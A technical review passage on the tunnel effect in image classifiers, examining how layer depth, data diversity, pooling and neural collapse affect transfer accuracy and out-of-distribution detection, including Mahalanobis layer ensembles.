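Going from 10 to 100 classes raised the retained share by 50 percentage points, whereas using seven times as many images made almost no difference. The networks with 100 classes don't seem to have kept their transfer accuracy only because they had learned too little to compress. With 100 images per class and augmentation, VGGm-11 classified only 33% of test images correctly. With 700 images per class, its accuracy rose to 62%, yet the retained share hardly changed.

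A plausible reason is that a network must preserve more distinctions to separate more classes, and some of those distinctions are also useful for new classes. This fits the result for VGG-19, where the numerical rank collapses to about the number of classes. The experiment doesn't test the effect of similarity between classes, so it can't show whether a hundred dog breeds would have the same effect as a hundred unrelated objects.

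### Augmentation and image size

Augmentation and larger images helped convolutional networks consistently, but the pattern was different in ViTs. For networks trained on ImageNet-100, the average performance retained was:

| Network | 32 pixels, no augmentation | 224 pixels, no augmentation | 32 pixels, augmentation | 224 pixels, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGm-17 | 46% | 64% | 66% | 89% |
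| ResNet-18 | 41% | 81% | 72% | 88% |
| ResNet-34 | 39% | 65% | 69% | 79% |
| ViT-Tiny, 12 blocks | 95% | 64% | 96% | 93% |
| ViT-Tiny+, 18 blocks | 92% | 55% | 95% | 93% |

Without augmentation, the ViTs retained much less at the higher resolution. The average over all designs hides this reversal.

The ViTs could score high on small images without having good final features. When ViT-Tiny was trained without augmentation, its penultimate layer had an average transfer accuracy of about 32% at both image sizes. Dividing the accuracy on each dataset by the share retained gives an average of about 34% for the best layers at 32 pixels and 47% at 224 pixels. The network trained on large images therefore developed better features partway through, but by the penultimate layer its accuracy had fallen to about the same level as that of the network trained on small images.

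Most of the gain in retained performance from higher resolution came between 64 and 128 pixels. There was no significant difference between 32 and 64 pixels, or between 128 and 224.

In VGGm-17, larger images shortened the tunnel from layers 9–16 to layers 13–16. The numerical rank of the features also stayed much higher in the later layers, consistent with the link between rank and transfer that Masarczyk and colleagues found.

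### Pooling, depth and over-parameterization

Harun and colleagues also found that early pooling strengthens the tunnel. VGGm has five max-pooling steps, which each halve the width and height of the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small square. Five halvings reduce a 32 by 32 image to a single position. A variant without the first two steps ends with 4 by 4 maps, which keep more of the spatial layout. In the 11-layer version trained with augmentation, this change raised the retained share from 87% to 99%. Without augmentation, the share rose from 79% to 87%, which still counts as a medium tunnel. Larger images may help partly for the same reason, since five halvings of a 224 by 224 image leave a 7 by 7 map.

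The depth result agrees with the 2023 study's MLP experiment. If extra layers mostly extend the tunnel, a deeper network has more layers in which to compress its features, and its last layer should transfer less well. But VGGm-17 also has more parameters than VGGm-11 (20.1 million compared with 9.5 million), so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and size.

The same problem affects the test of over-parameterization, which Masarczyk and colleagues regarded as the source of the tunnel. Harun and colleagues measured it as the number of parameters divided by the number of training images, and compared VGGm-11, at 74.7, with ResNet-34, at 168.4. The retained share fell from 87.22% to 62.78%. Besides the number of parameters, however, the two networks differ in:

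- depth, with 11 layers in one and 34 in the other;
- the size of the first filter, which is 3 by 3 in VGGm and 7 by 7 in ResNet;
- the presence of skip connections.

So this comparison can't show that over-parameterization causes the difference. The paper presents its comparison of VGGm-17 with ResNet-18 as a test of the first filter's size, but that comparison has a similar weakness because the rest of the design also changes.

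To separate the effects of these variables, Harun and colleagues fitted a regression model that predicts the share of performance retained from eight properties of each network and its training. They then used SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input. The number of classes had the largest influence, and augmentation had the second-largest positive influence. Over-parameterization had a minor negative influence, and the choice between a convolutional network and a ViT mattered least. The model accounted for 62% of the variation in the share retained. This kind of analysis can attribute influence unreliably when variables rise together, as depth and parameter count do here.

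The runs with different numbers of images per class offer a cleaner test of over-parameterization, although the paper presents them as a test of dataset size. The network and the number of classes stayed the same, while parameters per training image fell from about 946 to about 135. If this ratio were the main cause of the tunnel, the retained share should have risen considerably, but it fell slightly, from 79.57% to 77.19%. This supports the conclusion that over-parameterization, at least by this measure, plays a small part. Extra depth could still matter because it gives compression more steps in which to accumulate.

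### Networks trained on ImageNet-1K

Harun and colleagues separately probed eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Three were trained with labels from the start, and the other five were first trained with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the images alone, for example by reconstructing hidden patches.

| Network | Training method | Performance retained |
|---|---|---|
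| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 82.0% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV, self-supervised | 86.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised | 95.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B V2 | FCMAE, self-supervised | 95.4% |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 96.2% |
| ViT-B | MAE, self-supervised | 97.9% |
| ViT-B | MUGS, self-supervised | 99.5% |
| ViT-B | DINO, self-supervised | 99.7% |

The paper concludes that only the two ResNet-50s have tunnels and calls them weak, but both are medium by its own thresholds. ConvNeXt-B is also convolutional, so convolution alone doesn't explain the difference. If over-parameterization explained it, the other networks would have the tunnels instead, because they have 67 to 69 parameters per training image and ResNet-50 has only about 20.

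The average also hides large differences between tasks, and the same network can have almost no tunnel for one new task and a strong one for another. Linear probes at the end of the supervised ResNet-50 retained more than 99% of the best accuracy found at any layer on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which contain everyday objects, but 66% on flower species and 37% on aircraft models. The supervised ViT-B retained 87% on the same aircraft dataset.

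### The revised hypothesis and its challenges

Harun and colleagues proposed a revised tunnel effect hypothesis, in which the extractor is the first $K$ of a network's $N$ layers and $K$ is proportional to the diversity of the training inputs. Under this hypothesis, no tunnel forms when the inputs are diverse enough that $K=N$. They count more classes, augmentation and higher resolution as sources of diversity.

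The evidence supports a weaker claim, that these three changes often reduce the tunnel. The study couldn't test proportionality because it had no single measure of diversity to plot $K$ against. Increasing the number of images per class also adds variety, but it had little effect. Removing two pooling steps had a large effect even though the data stayed the same. The revised hypothesis also doesn't account for the ViTs that retained less at higher resolution.

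Harun and colleagues also disputed the finding that tunnels are interchangeable between tasks. They trained ResNet-18 on fifty classes of ImageNet-100 and then on the other fifty. When they combined the first extractor with the second tunnel, accuracy on the first fifty classes fell from 74.4% to 54.3% with 224-pixel images and from 64.0% to 37.6% with 32-pixel images. The corresponding swap in VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 had caused no loss. The later layers of ResNet-18 had evidently learned something specific to their task, even though they counted as tunnel under the rule based on 95% of final accuracy.

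The experiments with reduced logits in *Unpacking Softmax* are stronger evidence against explaining the tunnel by data diversity alone, because Masarczyk and colleagues left the training data unchanged. On ImageNet-100, reducing the logits raised the transfer drop from 6% to 52% in ResNet-34 and from 5% to 50% in ResNet-50. Diverse training data therefore don't prevent a tunnel if other training conditions favour one. Diversity may still have limited the damage, since the same change raised the drop in ResNet-34 only from 5% to 23% on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-1K has more images as well as more classes, so this comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

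The two groups also report different results for ordinary training. The 6% drop for ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100 is much smaller than the drop Harun and colleagues found. Their ResNet-34 lost 21% of its best accuracy, even with large images and augmentation. Different test datasets or training settings could explain the gap, and the result for aircraft shows how much the choice of dataset matters.

*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) likewise finds that the loss in transformers depends on the new task. In an ImageNet-trained ViT with 86 million parameters, the final layers perform worse in probes the more the new data differ from the training data. This is compatible with the small average loss that Harun and colleagues found in a ViT of about the same size, because the loss could be larger on the least familiar of the eight datasets they averaged over.

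*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* covers 15 pretrained vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters and 18 datasets. In a supervised ViT with 307 million parameters, the output of the last block gave an average accuracy of 66.0%, and the best location in the network gave 70.4%. For a model of the same size from the self-supervised DINOv3 family, the figures were 79.8% and 81.5%. The potential gain from choosing a better location shrank as the scale of pretraining grew, which is broadly consistent with the revised hypothesis. The gain was larger on unfamiliar data. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple drawings, using the best location raised DINOv3's accuracy from 61% to 68%.

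Some of this gain is available without using an earlier layer. The study probed the outputs of individual components inside transformer blocks as well as the outputs of whole blocks. Reading the feedforward activations of the last block recovered 42% of the available gain on average, while choosing the best depth but still reading the whole block's output recovered 32%. When accuracy drops at the end of a transformer, some of the useful features may therefore still be accessible inside the last block.

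## Whether compression helps or harms novelty detection

Detectors do not necessarily get worse inside the tunnel, even though linear probes lose accuracy on new classes there. Compression can make new classes harder to tell from one another while making them easier to tell from the training data. For the Mahalanobis score, whether compression helps depends on how the layer compresses the features and how the detector estimates the covariance.

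### Linear rescaling leaves the score unchanged

Suppose a layer replaces every feature vector $z$ with $z' = Az + b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The class means become $A\mu_c + b$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The squared distance to a class mean in the new features is then

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top A^\top\,(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A\,(z-\mu_c) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c),$$

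because $(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} = (A^\top)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}$ and the factors of $A$ cancel. The layer could shrink one direction a thousandfold, which would reduce the numerical rank, and the Mahalanobis score of every input would stay the same. A falling rank is therefore not enough to show that detection has become harder.

Linear compression can harm the score in three ways:

- **Lost information.** If $A$ isn't invertible, the layer sends different inputs to the same features.
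- **A singular covariance.** If the training features don't vary at all along some direction, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. A common substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives that direction no weight, even if an OOD input differs from all the training data along it.
- **Regularization.** To keep the inverse stable, practitioners often add a small constant to every variance. The constant hardly affects directions with a large variance, but it can swamp those that the layer has compressed.

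Neural collapse pushes the covariance towards being singular, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that complete collapse requires prolonged training. Most networks don't collapse completely, so their covariance is only nearly singular, and the score depends on the constant added to the covariance.

### Two points in a compressed layer

The two-point example from the first section shows how compression can make one kind of novelty easier to detect and another harder. The class means were $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the within-class variances were 0.25 and 1. Point A is at $(1,4)$, far out along the second feature, and point B is at $(0,0)$, midway between the class means.

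Suppose a later layer multiplies the second feature by 0.01, which moves A to $(1,0.04)$ and reduces that feature's variance to 0.0001. The layer also reduces each class's variance along the first feature from 0.25 to 0.01, without moving the class means or B. The detector may then add 0.01 to both variances for stability.

| | Original layer | Compressed layer | Compressed layer, 0.01 added |
|---|---|---|---|
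| Variances used by the score | 0.25 and 1 | 0.01 and 0.0001 | 0.02 and 0.0101 |
| Score of A | 16 | 16 | 0.16 |
| Score of B | 4 | 100 | 50 |
| Threshold accepting 95% of ID inputs | about 6 | about 6 | about 1.9 |
| Points detected | A | A and B | B |

The threshold falls in the last column because the added constant also lowers the scores of ID inputs. Nearly all of an ID input's score now comes from the first feature, whose true variance is only half the value used in the score. The 95th percentile of the ID scores is therefore about half of 3.84, the 95th percentile of a squared standard Gaussian variable.

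Without the added constant, the compressed layer is better than the original one because the detector catches both points. A's score falls from 16 to 0.16 only because the constant is a hundred times larger than the compressed feature's variance. A constant of 0.00001 would leave A's score at about 14.5, still well above the threshold. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) uses a constant of this size, but first scales each vector of 512 features to length 1. The average variance per feature is then at most 1/512, or about 0.002, so even 0.00001 could matter along the directions with the least variance.

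The same example can show how compression harms transfer without harming detection. Suppose a new task has one class at $(0,4)$ and another at $(0,-4)$. If a layer sets the second feature to zero, both classes map to $(0,0)$. No probe on that layer can tell them apart, but a detector that uses the first feature can still recognize both as new.

The opposite can happen to new classes at $(1,4)$ and $(1,-4)$ in the layer with the added constant. Their second features are now 0.04 and −0.04. A probe can still separate them by giving this feature a large weight, but the detector gives both a score of 0.16 and accepts them. A probe might also fail here if its training stops early or penalizes large weights, so a drop in probe accuracy doesn't prove that a layer has destroyed information.

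### Whether unfamiliar inputs stay between the classes

B's higher score depends on B staying midway between the classes while they contract. A linear layer couldn't contract the classes this way, because it would scale the class means and the points around them by the same factor. A nonlinear layer could, for example by pushing positive values of the first feature towards 1 and negative values towards −1. But that layer would leave only inputs close to zero in the middle and move most other unfamiliar inputs towards one of the classes. With the added constant, the detector would miss B if B came within about 0.2 of either class mean.

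Some evidence suggests that OOD inputs stay away from the class means. Liu and Qin (2025), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, report that ID features lie farther from the origin than OOD features, and use the length of the feature vector in their detector. This finding matches the assumption about B in the two-class example, where the origin is the midpoint between the classes. In real networks, the origin and the centre of the class means can be different points.

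Other researchers train the network to separate ID and OOD features. *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu et al., 2025) uses a loss function that confines OOD features to directions perpendicular to the main ones used by ID features. Training with this loss requires OOD examples.

### Collapse and detection across one network's layers

Harun and colleagues compared detection and transfer directly in their 2025 paper on controlling neural collapse. They trained VGG17, a shortened VGG-19, on ImageNet-100 and measured both kinds of error at various layers, using four OOD datasets. Their main measure of collapse was

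$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. A lower value means stronger collapse. NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error, so the more collapsed layers tended to detect better and transfer worse. The paper reports the same pattern for ResNet-18.

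This is evidence against assuming that layers with poor transfer must also be poor at detection, but the correlations account for only about 59% and 36% of the variation. Before calculating them, Harun and colleagues rescaled the errors on each OOD dataset so that the best layer scored 0 and the worst scored 1. A dataset on which the error ranged from 98% to 99% would therefore count as much as one on which it ranged from 40% to 90%. Depth is also a possible confounder, as it was for rank and transfer accuracy.

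NC1 also misses part of what the tunnel does, because the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$ counts only directions along which the class means differ. In the two-feature example, NC1 falls from 0.125 to 0.005 as the classes contract along the first feature, but compressing the second feature doesn't change it. With 100 classes, the class means differ along at most 99 directions, so in a layer with 512 features NC1 leaves out at least 413. An input like A could be unusual along any of them. The correlation suggests that tighter classes make points like B easier to detect, but it doesn't show that discarding other variation is harmless.

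### Separate layers for detection and transfer

Harun and colleagues concluded that one set of features can't serve both transfer and detection well, so they designed a network with a separate layer for each. An ordinary backbone, called the encoder, supplies the features for transfer. After it, a small network called the projector supplies more collapsed features for detection, and a classifier turns the projector's output into logits.

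Two changes limit collapse in the encoder. The first is an extra term in the training loss, which finds each image's nearest neighbour in the batch and pushes the two apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\neq n}\lVert\bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert,$$

where $\bar z$ is a feature vector scaled to length 1. The term estimates the entropy of the features, a measure of how spread out they are. If every class contracted to a point, the entropy would fall without limit, so the penalty discourages complete collapse. The second change replaces batch normalization, which rescales features using statistics of the whole training batch, with a method that treats each image separately. In VGG17, the entropy term lowered the encoder's transfer error from 44.6% to 41.9%, while the change of normalization lowered it from 52.0% to 41.9%.

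Harun and colleagues set the weights of the two-layer projector to a simplex equiangular tight frame, the evenly spaced arrangement found in neural collapse. They kept these weights fixed during training and scaled the projector's output to length 1. Only the encoder and classifier learn, so the classes cluster in the projector because the encoder learns to produce features that the projector maps into clusters. A trainable projector in the same position gave a less collapsed output and an FPR95 of 74.0%, compared with 65.1% for the fixed one.

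The table gives averages over eight OOD datasets for networks trained on ImageNet-100.

| Network | Layer | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 65.10% | 66.36% |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 87.62% | 41.85% |
| VGG17, classifier also fixed | Projector | 0.088 | 69.49% | 84.37% |
| VGG17, classifier also fixed | Encoder | 3.794 | 90.59% | 57.42% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.341 | 69.70% | 63.08% |
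| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 86.17% | 47.72% |
| ResNet-34 | Projector | 0.252 | 70.52% | 61.60% |
| ResNet-34 | Encoder | 0.737 | 85.06% | 50.65% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.748 | 83.16% | 63.53% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 90.89% | 52.63% |
| ViT-Small | Projector | 0.822 | 82.14% | 62.61% |
| ViT-Small | Encoder | 1.610 | 91.37% | 51.05% |

In every network, the projector was better at OOD detection and the encoder was better at transfer. *Unpacking Softmax* found a similar tradeoff in its experiments with reduced logits, where the networks lost transfer accuracy but improved at OOD detection.

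The absolute detection results are poor. At this threshold, an uninformative score would accept 95% of OOD inputs. Versions of the networks without either the projector or the entropy term were close to this level, with an average FPR95 of 94.9% for VGG17, 97.4% for ResNet-18 and 90.2% for ViT-Tiny. Results also varied widely between datasets. In the main VGG17, the projector reduced FPR95 from 98% to 48% on CIFAR-100, but FPR95 on the aircraft images was about 99% at both layers.

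### More collapse does not always mean better detection

Among the VGG17 variants that Harun and colleagues trained, networks with more collapsed projectors did not consistently detect better, which suggests that collapse itself does not determine detection performance.

| VGG17 variant | NC1 of projector | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier also fixed | 0.088 | 69.49% |
| No entropy term | 0.260 | 67.46% |
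| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73% |
| Batch normalization | 0.372 | 69.47% |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37% |
| Main version | 0.393 | 65.10% |
| Entropy term doubled | 0.428 | 65.87% |
| Squared-error loss | 0.469 | 71.84% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00% |
| Output not scaled to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.93% |

Across these ten networks, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is only about 0.07. Without the one-layer projector, an outlier, it is about 0.2. That projector is slightly more collapsed than the main version, yet it detects no better than its own encoder, which has an NC1 of 1.673 and an FPR95 of 86.55%. The ordinary VGG17 is another exception because it is more collapsed (NC1 of 0.766) than the main version's encoder but has a higher FPR95.

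The table gives one result per variant, so small differences may be due to chance. Even so, the projector's advantage over the encoder seems to depend on more than the degree of collapse measured by NC1. Its position in the network, its fixed weights and the way its output reaches the classifier could all contribute.

Ray reports a direct counterexample, although the evidence is weak. He trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra loss that pulls each feature vector towards its class centre. In one training run of each version, CenterLoss slightly increased classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. Across five runs with CenterLoss, the AUROC was 93.37% with a spread of 0.85 percentage points, so the 1.17-point drop could easily be chance. The final score also came from a small network that combined the Mahalanobis score with two other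 signals. That network had been trained on house numbers and random noise, which were two of the three kinds of OOD data in the test.

Ray suggests that very tight clusters either make points between classes harder to detect or distort the covariance. The first explanation is the opposite of what happens to B, and it would hold only if the tighter training also drew unfamiliar inputs into the clusters. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes a failure more like the one at A to compression. It argues that neural collapse concentrates features along the directions that separate classes, which leaves detectors unable to recognize OOD inputs with simple geometric structure.

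Researchers disagree about what a 2023 paper by Haas, Yolland and Rabus found. Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that scaling features to length 1 induces neural collapse and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as evidence that features close to neural collapse harm detection and that the scaling partly corrects this. The 2023 paper's title links both neural collapse and the scaling with improved detection, which favours the first reading. The VGG17 results also fit that reading, since scaling the projector's output lowered both NC1 and FPR95.

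### What the energy score leaves out

Harun and colleagues didn't use a Mahalanobis score. They used the energy score, which they calculated from the logits $f_1,\dots,f_C$. In the form where higher values indicate more typical inputs, it is

$$S(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(f_k(x)).$$

The minus sign in the paper's version of this formula is probably a misprint, because it conflicts with the paper's rule of accepting inputs with high scores, and the figure captions describe ID images as having the higher scores. The paper also doesn't explain how it obtained logits from the encoder, which is designed without a classifier. But it reports a classification error for the encoder on ImageNet-100, so some classifier must have produced the predictions, perhaps a linear probe.

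The choice of score matters because logits contain only the information that the classifier uses from the features. In the original layer of the two-point example, the classifier derived from the two Gaussians has logits $4z_1-2$ and $-4z_1-2$, where $z_1$ is the first feature. The energy score is about −1.3 at B and about 2.0 at A, which is exactly the score at the mean of the first class because the second feature doesn't enter the logits. The energy score therefore flags B but not A, and the Mahalanobis score at this layer does the reverse.

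The logits of a linear classifier with 100 classes depend on at most 100 directions of a 512-feature layer. The energy score is computed from those logits, so it can't use much of the extra variation that a less collapsed encoder preserves. The results show that the projector's logits detect OOD inputs better than the encoder's, but they don't show whether a Mahalanobis score would also work better on the projector or would gain more from the encoder's additional directions.

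The choice of OOD data also limits the conclusion. Harun and colleagues define OOD inputs as members of new classes, and most of their datasets contain photographs of objects, animals or plants. The old and new classes aren't perfectly separated. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and the pets dataset contains cat and dog breeds, although ImageNet-100 already includes many dog breeds. None of the eight datasets isolates a change that is irrelevant to the class, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. A network can classify accurately without preserving information about such a change, and detectors that use the last hidden layer have failed on medical images of this kind.

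## Mahalanobis scores combined across layers

Lee and colleagues computed a Mahalanobis score at several layers and combined the scores in a weighted sum, to use information that later layers discard. In benchmarks, this layer ensemble is called MDSEns, and the version that uses only the penultimate layer is called MDS. In recent comparisons, the ensemble ranks first on medical images but performs close to chance on ImageNet-1K.

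### The algorithm

The first two steps need only the ID training set:

1. Choose $L$ layers and reduce the output of each to a vector $z_\ell$ by average pooling. Lee and colleagues used the output of every block of the network.
2. At each layer, compute the class means $\mu_{\ell,c}$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ shared by all classes.

For a new image $x$, the detector repeats three steps at every layer:

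3. Find the class $\hat c$ with the nearest mean, where $d_\ell^2(x,c)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$ at layer $\ell$.
4. Change every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces this distance: $\hat x=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x d_\ell^2(x,\hat c)\right)$.
5. Pass $\hat x$ through the network and record the layer's score, $M_\ell=\min_c d_\ell^2(\hat x,c)$.

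The last step combines the layers:

6. Compute the weighted sum $S(x)=\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$ and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.

Without pooling, the second step would be impractical because the roughly 400,000 activations partway through ResNet-50 would require a covariance matrix with about 80 billion distinct entries, compared with about 131,000 for the 512 pooled features.

Like an adversarial attack, the perturbation in step 4 changes every pixel slightly, but it makes the image more typical. It lowers the scores of both ID and OOD images, so it helps only if it widens the gap between the two groups' scores. Lee and colleagues used validation data to choose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. The gradient differs between layers, so each layer needs its own perturbed copy of the image and extra passes through the network.

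To find the weights, they fitted a logistic regression to the layer scores. If high scores mean unusual images, it models the probability that an image is OOD as

$$P(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\beta-\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell\right)}.$$

The validation set had 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images. A layer whose score doesn't help to separate the two groups should get a weight near zero. For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, the OOD validation images came from the same dataset as the OOD test images, so the original results show how well the ensemble works when its developer already has examples of the kind of OOD data it will be used on.

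### The original results

Lee and colleagues measured the contribution of each part with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD data.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.45% |
| Mahalanobis, final layer | 93.92% | 45.49% |
| Final layer, with perturbation | 98.30% | 7.74% |
| All layers, no perturbation | 98.37% | 8.55% |
| All layers, with perturbation | 99.14% | 3.58% |

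ODIN, the strongest earlier method, applies a temperature to the softmax and perturbs the image in a similar way. The ensemble had a higher AUROC than ODIN on every pair of datasets in the paper. Combining layers only partly explains this success, because perturbing the image improved detection from the final layer almost as much.

These were strong results in 2018, but the experiments used only 32 by 32 pixel images and at most a hundred classes. Lee and colleagues also shrank two of the OOD datasets, TinyImageNet and the scene photographs of LSUN, to that size. Shrinking can leave visual traces, which may have made those datasets easier to detect than new objects would be in practice.

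### Adversarial images in place of OOD examples

A developer usually doesn't know what kind of OOD images to expect. Lee and colleagues therefore also tuned the weights and $\varepsilon$ without OOD images, using adversarial versions of ID images. They made these with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the classification error. The table gives the FPR95 of the ensemble on ResNet-34.

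| Training data | OOD data | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 3.6% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 9.1% | 43.4% |

The paper's introduction claims that the method performs as well when tuned this way. This roughly holds for two of the CIFAR-10 comparisons but not for CIFAR-100, where the ensemble accepted between three and seven times as many OOD images. The drop in performance also depends on the network. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 17.5% to 37.8% on house numbers but hardly changed on the other two datasets.

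A likely reason is that FGSM adds fine noise across the whole image, and the layers that respond most to such noise may not be the ones that respond most to an unfamiliar object. Tuning on FGSM didn't always work well for detecting other adversarial attacks either. One such attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, the ensemble detected DeepFool images with an AUROC of 91.6% when tuned on them and 78.1% when tuned on FGSM.

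Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, report a similar dependence on tuning data for another layer-wise detector. They replaced the Mahalanobis distance with the Fisher–Rao distance, which accounts for differences between distributions in spread as well as mean, and also used the logits. Compared with the ensemble of Lee and colleagues, their detector increased the average share of OOD images rejected at the 95% threshold by 11.2% when both were tuned on OOD data, but by only 2.5% when tuned on adversarial data.

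### Equal weights and the scale of each layer

Giving every layer the same weight avoids tuning, but the scores must then be on a comparable scale. Mahalanobis scores usually aren't, because they grow with the number of features. If a layer has $d$ Gaussian features and the class means and covariance are known exactly, the squared distance of an ID input from its own class mean has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. The standard deviation would be 32 for a layer with 512 features and 64 for a layer with 2,048. In an unweighted sum, the wider layer would have more influence even if it was no better at detecting novelty.

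Suppose the scores of ID images have a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50 at layer A, and a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5 at layer B. A new image scores 650 at layer A and 130 at layer B. Standardization subtracts each layer's ID mean and divides by its ID standard deviation. If the two layers' scores are independent, the results are as follows.

| | Layer A | Layer B | Raw sum | Sum after standardization |
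|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID mean | 600 | 100 | 700 | 0 |
| ID standard deviation | 50 | 5 | 50.2 | 1.41 |
| New image | 650 | 130 | 780 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Standard deviations above the mean | 1 | 6 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

If the sums are roughly Gaussian, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images lies about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. The raw sum falls just below this threshold, so the detector misses the image despite its extremely unusual score at layer B. After standardization, the detector easily catches the image. The ID means and standard deviations should come from held-out images, because training images tend to get lower scores.

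A logistic regression can correct the scale through its weights, for example by giving layer B ten times the weight of layer A. Standardizing each layer's scores also corrects the scale and needs no OOD data, but it doesn't show which layers are useful. If a detector adds up the standardized scores of sixteen independent layers with equal weight, the sum has a standard deviation of 4. An image that scores 6 at one layer and 0 at the rest is then only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector misses it. With four layers, the image would be 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector would catch it. The multi-branch detector of Anthony and Kamnitsas reduces this dilution by keeping separate scores for groups of layers at different depths.

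Krumpl and colleagues tested equal weights using MDS++, a variant of the Mahalanobis score that first scales each feature vector to length 1. On average across natural, medical and industrial images, combining the layers modestly raised AUROC from 88.37% for the penultimate layer alone to 90.12%, and lowered FPR95 from 39.44% to 32.06%.

Some detectors avoid the problem of scale by using scores that have the same range at every layer. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, describe a detector that estimates an ID centre and an OOD centre at each layer from a stream of test images. At each layer, it scores an image between 0 and 1 by its relative distance to the two centres, then it takes the plain average over layers. They average because different kinds of image damage affect different layers. In their example, random noise made ID and OOD images harder to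 separate in deep layers, and blur did so in early layers. Scores with the same range can still have different spreads, so a plain average can give some layers more influence than others.

### Correlated layers

Layers are rarely independent, because each computes its features from the output of the previous one. If the standardized scores of two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$. For a correlation of 0.8, this is about 1.90, compared with 1.41 for independent layers, and the new image is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.9. A threshold that assumes independence would reject about 11% of ID images instead of 5%. Setting the threshold on the combined scores of held-out ID images avoids this error.

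Correlation can also make an image more suspicious. If ID scores are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8 between layers, ID images that score 1 at layer A average 0.8 at layer B, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The new image scores 1 at A but 6 at B, which is 8.7 standard deviations above that average. An equal-weight sum can't make use of this mismatch. The best weighted sum for detecting this image would give layer A a negative weight, so that a high score at B counts for more when the score at A is low.

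Learned weights are therefore hard to interpret. A layer with a small or negative weight may still carry useful information. If two layers produce nearly the same scores, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the combined score.

### When features outnumber examples

Every layer also needs a reliable covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate in a wide layer. A matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. With $N$ training images and $C$ classes, the covariance estimate shared across classes has rank at most $N-C$, so it has no inverse if $N-C$ is smaller than the number of features.

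The estimate can be poor even when the inverse exists. For one Gaussian class with $n$ training examples and $d$ features, the average squared distance of the training examples from their own mean is exactly

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\hat\mu)=\mathrm{Tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma)=d.$$

For new examples from the same distribution, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is approximately $dn/(n-d)$. With $d = 2{,}000$ features and $n = 5{,}000$ examples, it is about 3,330 instead of 2,000. The error arises because the estimated variance is too small along some directions, and inverting the covariance matrix gives those directions too much weight.

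*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) measured this effect in simulations. With 2,000 features and 5,000 training examples, the detector could recognize OOD points only if their distance, before squaring, was above about 62. With 20,000 examples, the limit fell to about 50, so a larger training set allows detection of OOD points closer to the training data.

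Another simulation had two ID classes with a shared covariance matrix and OOD points 8 standard deviations from the nearer class. With 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples per class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, while a method based on the local density of neighbouring points stayed above 80%. This case is especially hard for the Mahalanobis score because the total number of examples equals the number of features, which makes the estimated covariance matrix singular. With 10,000 examples per class, the gap narrowed.

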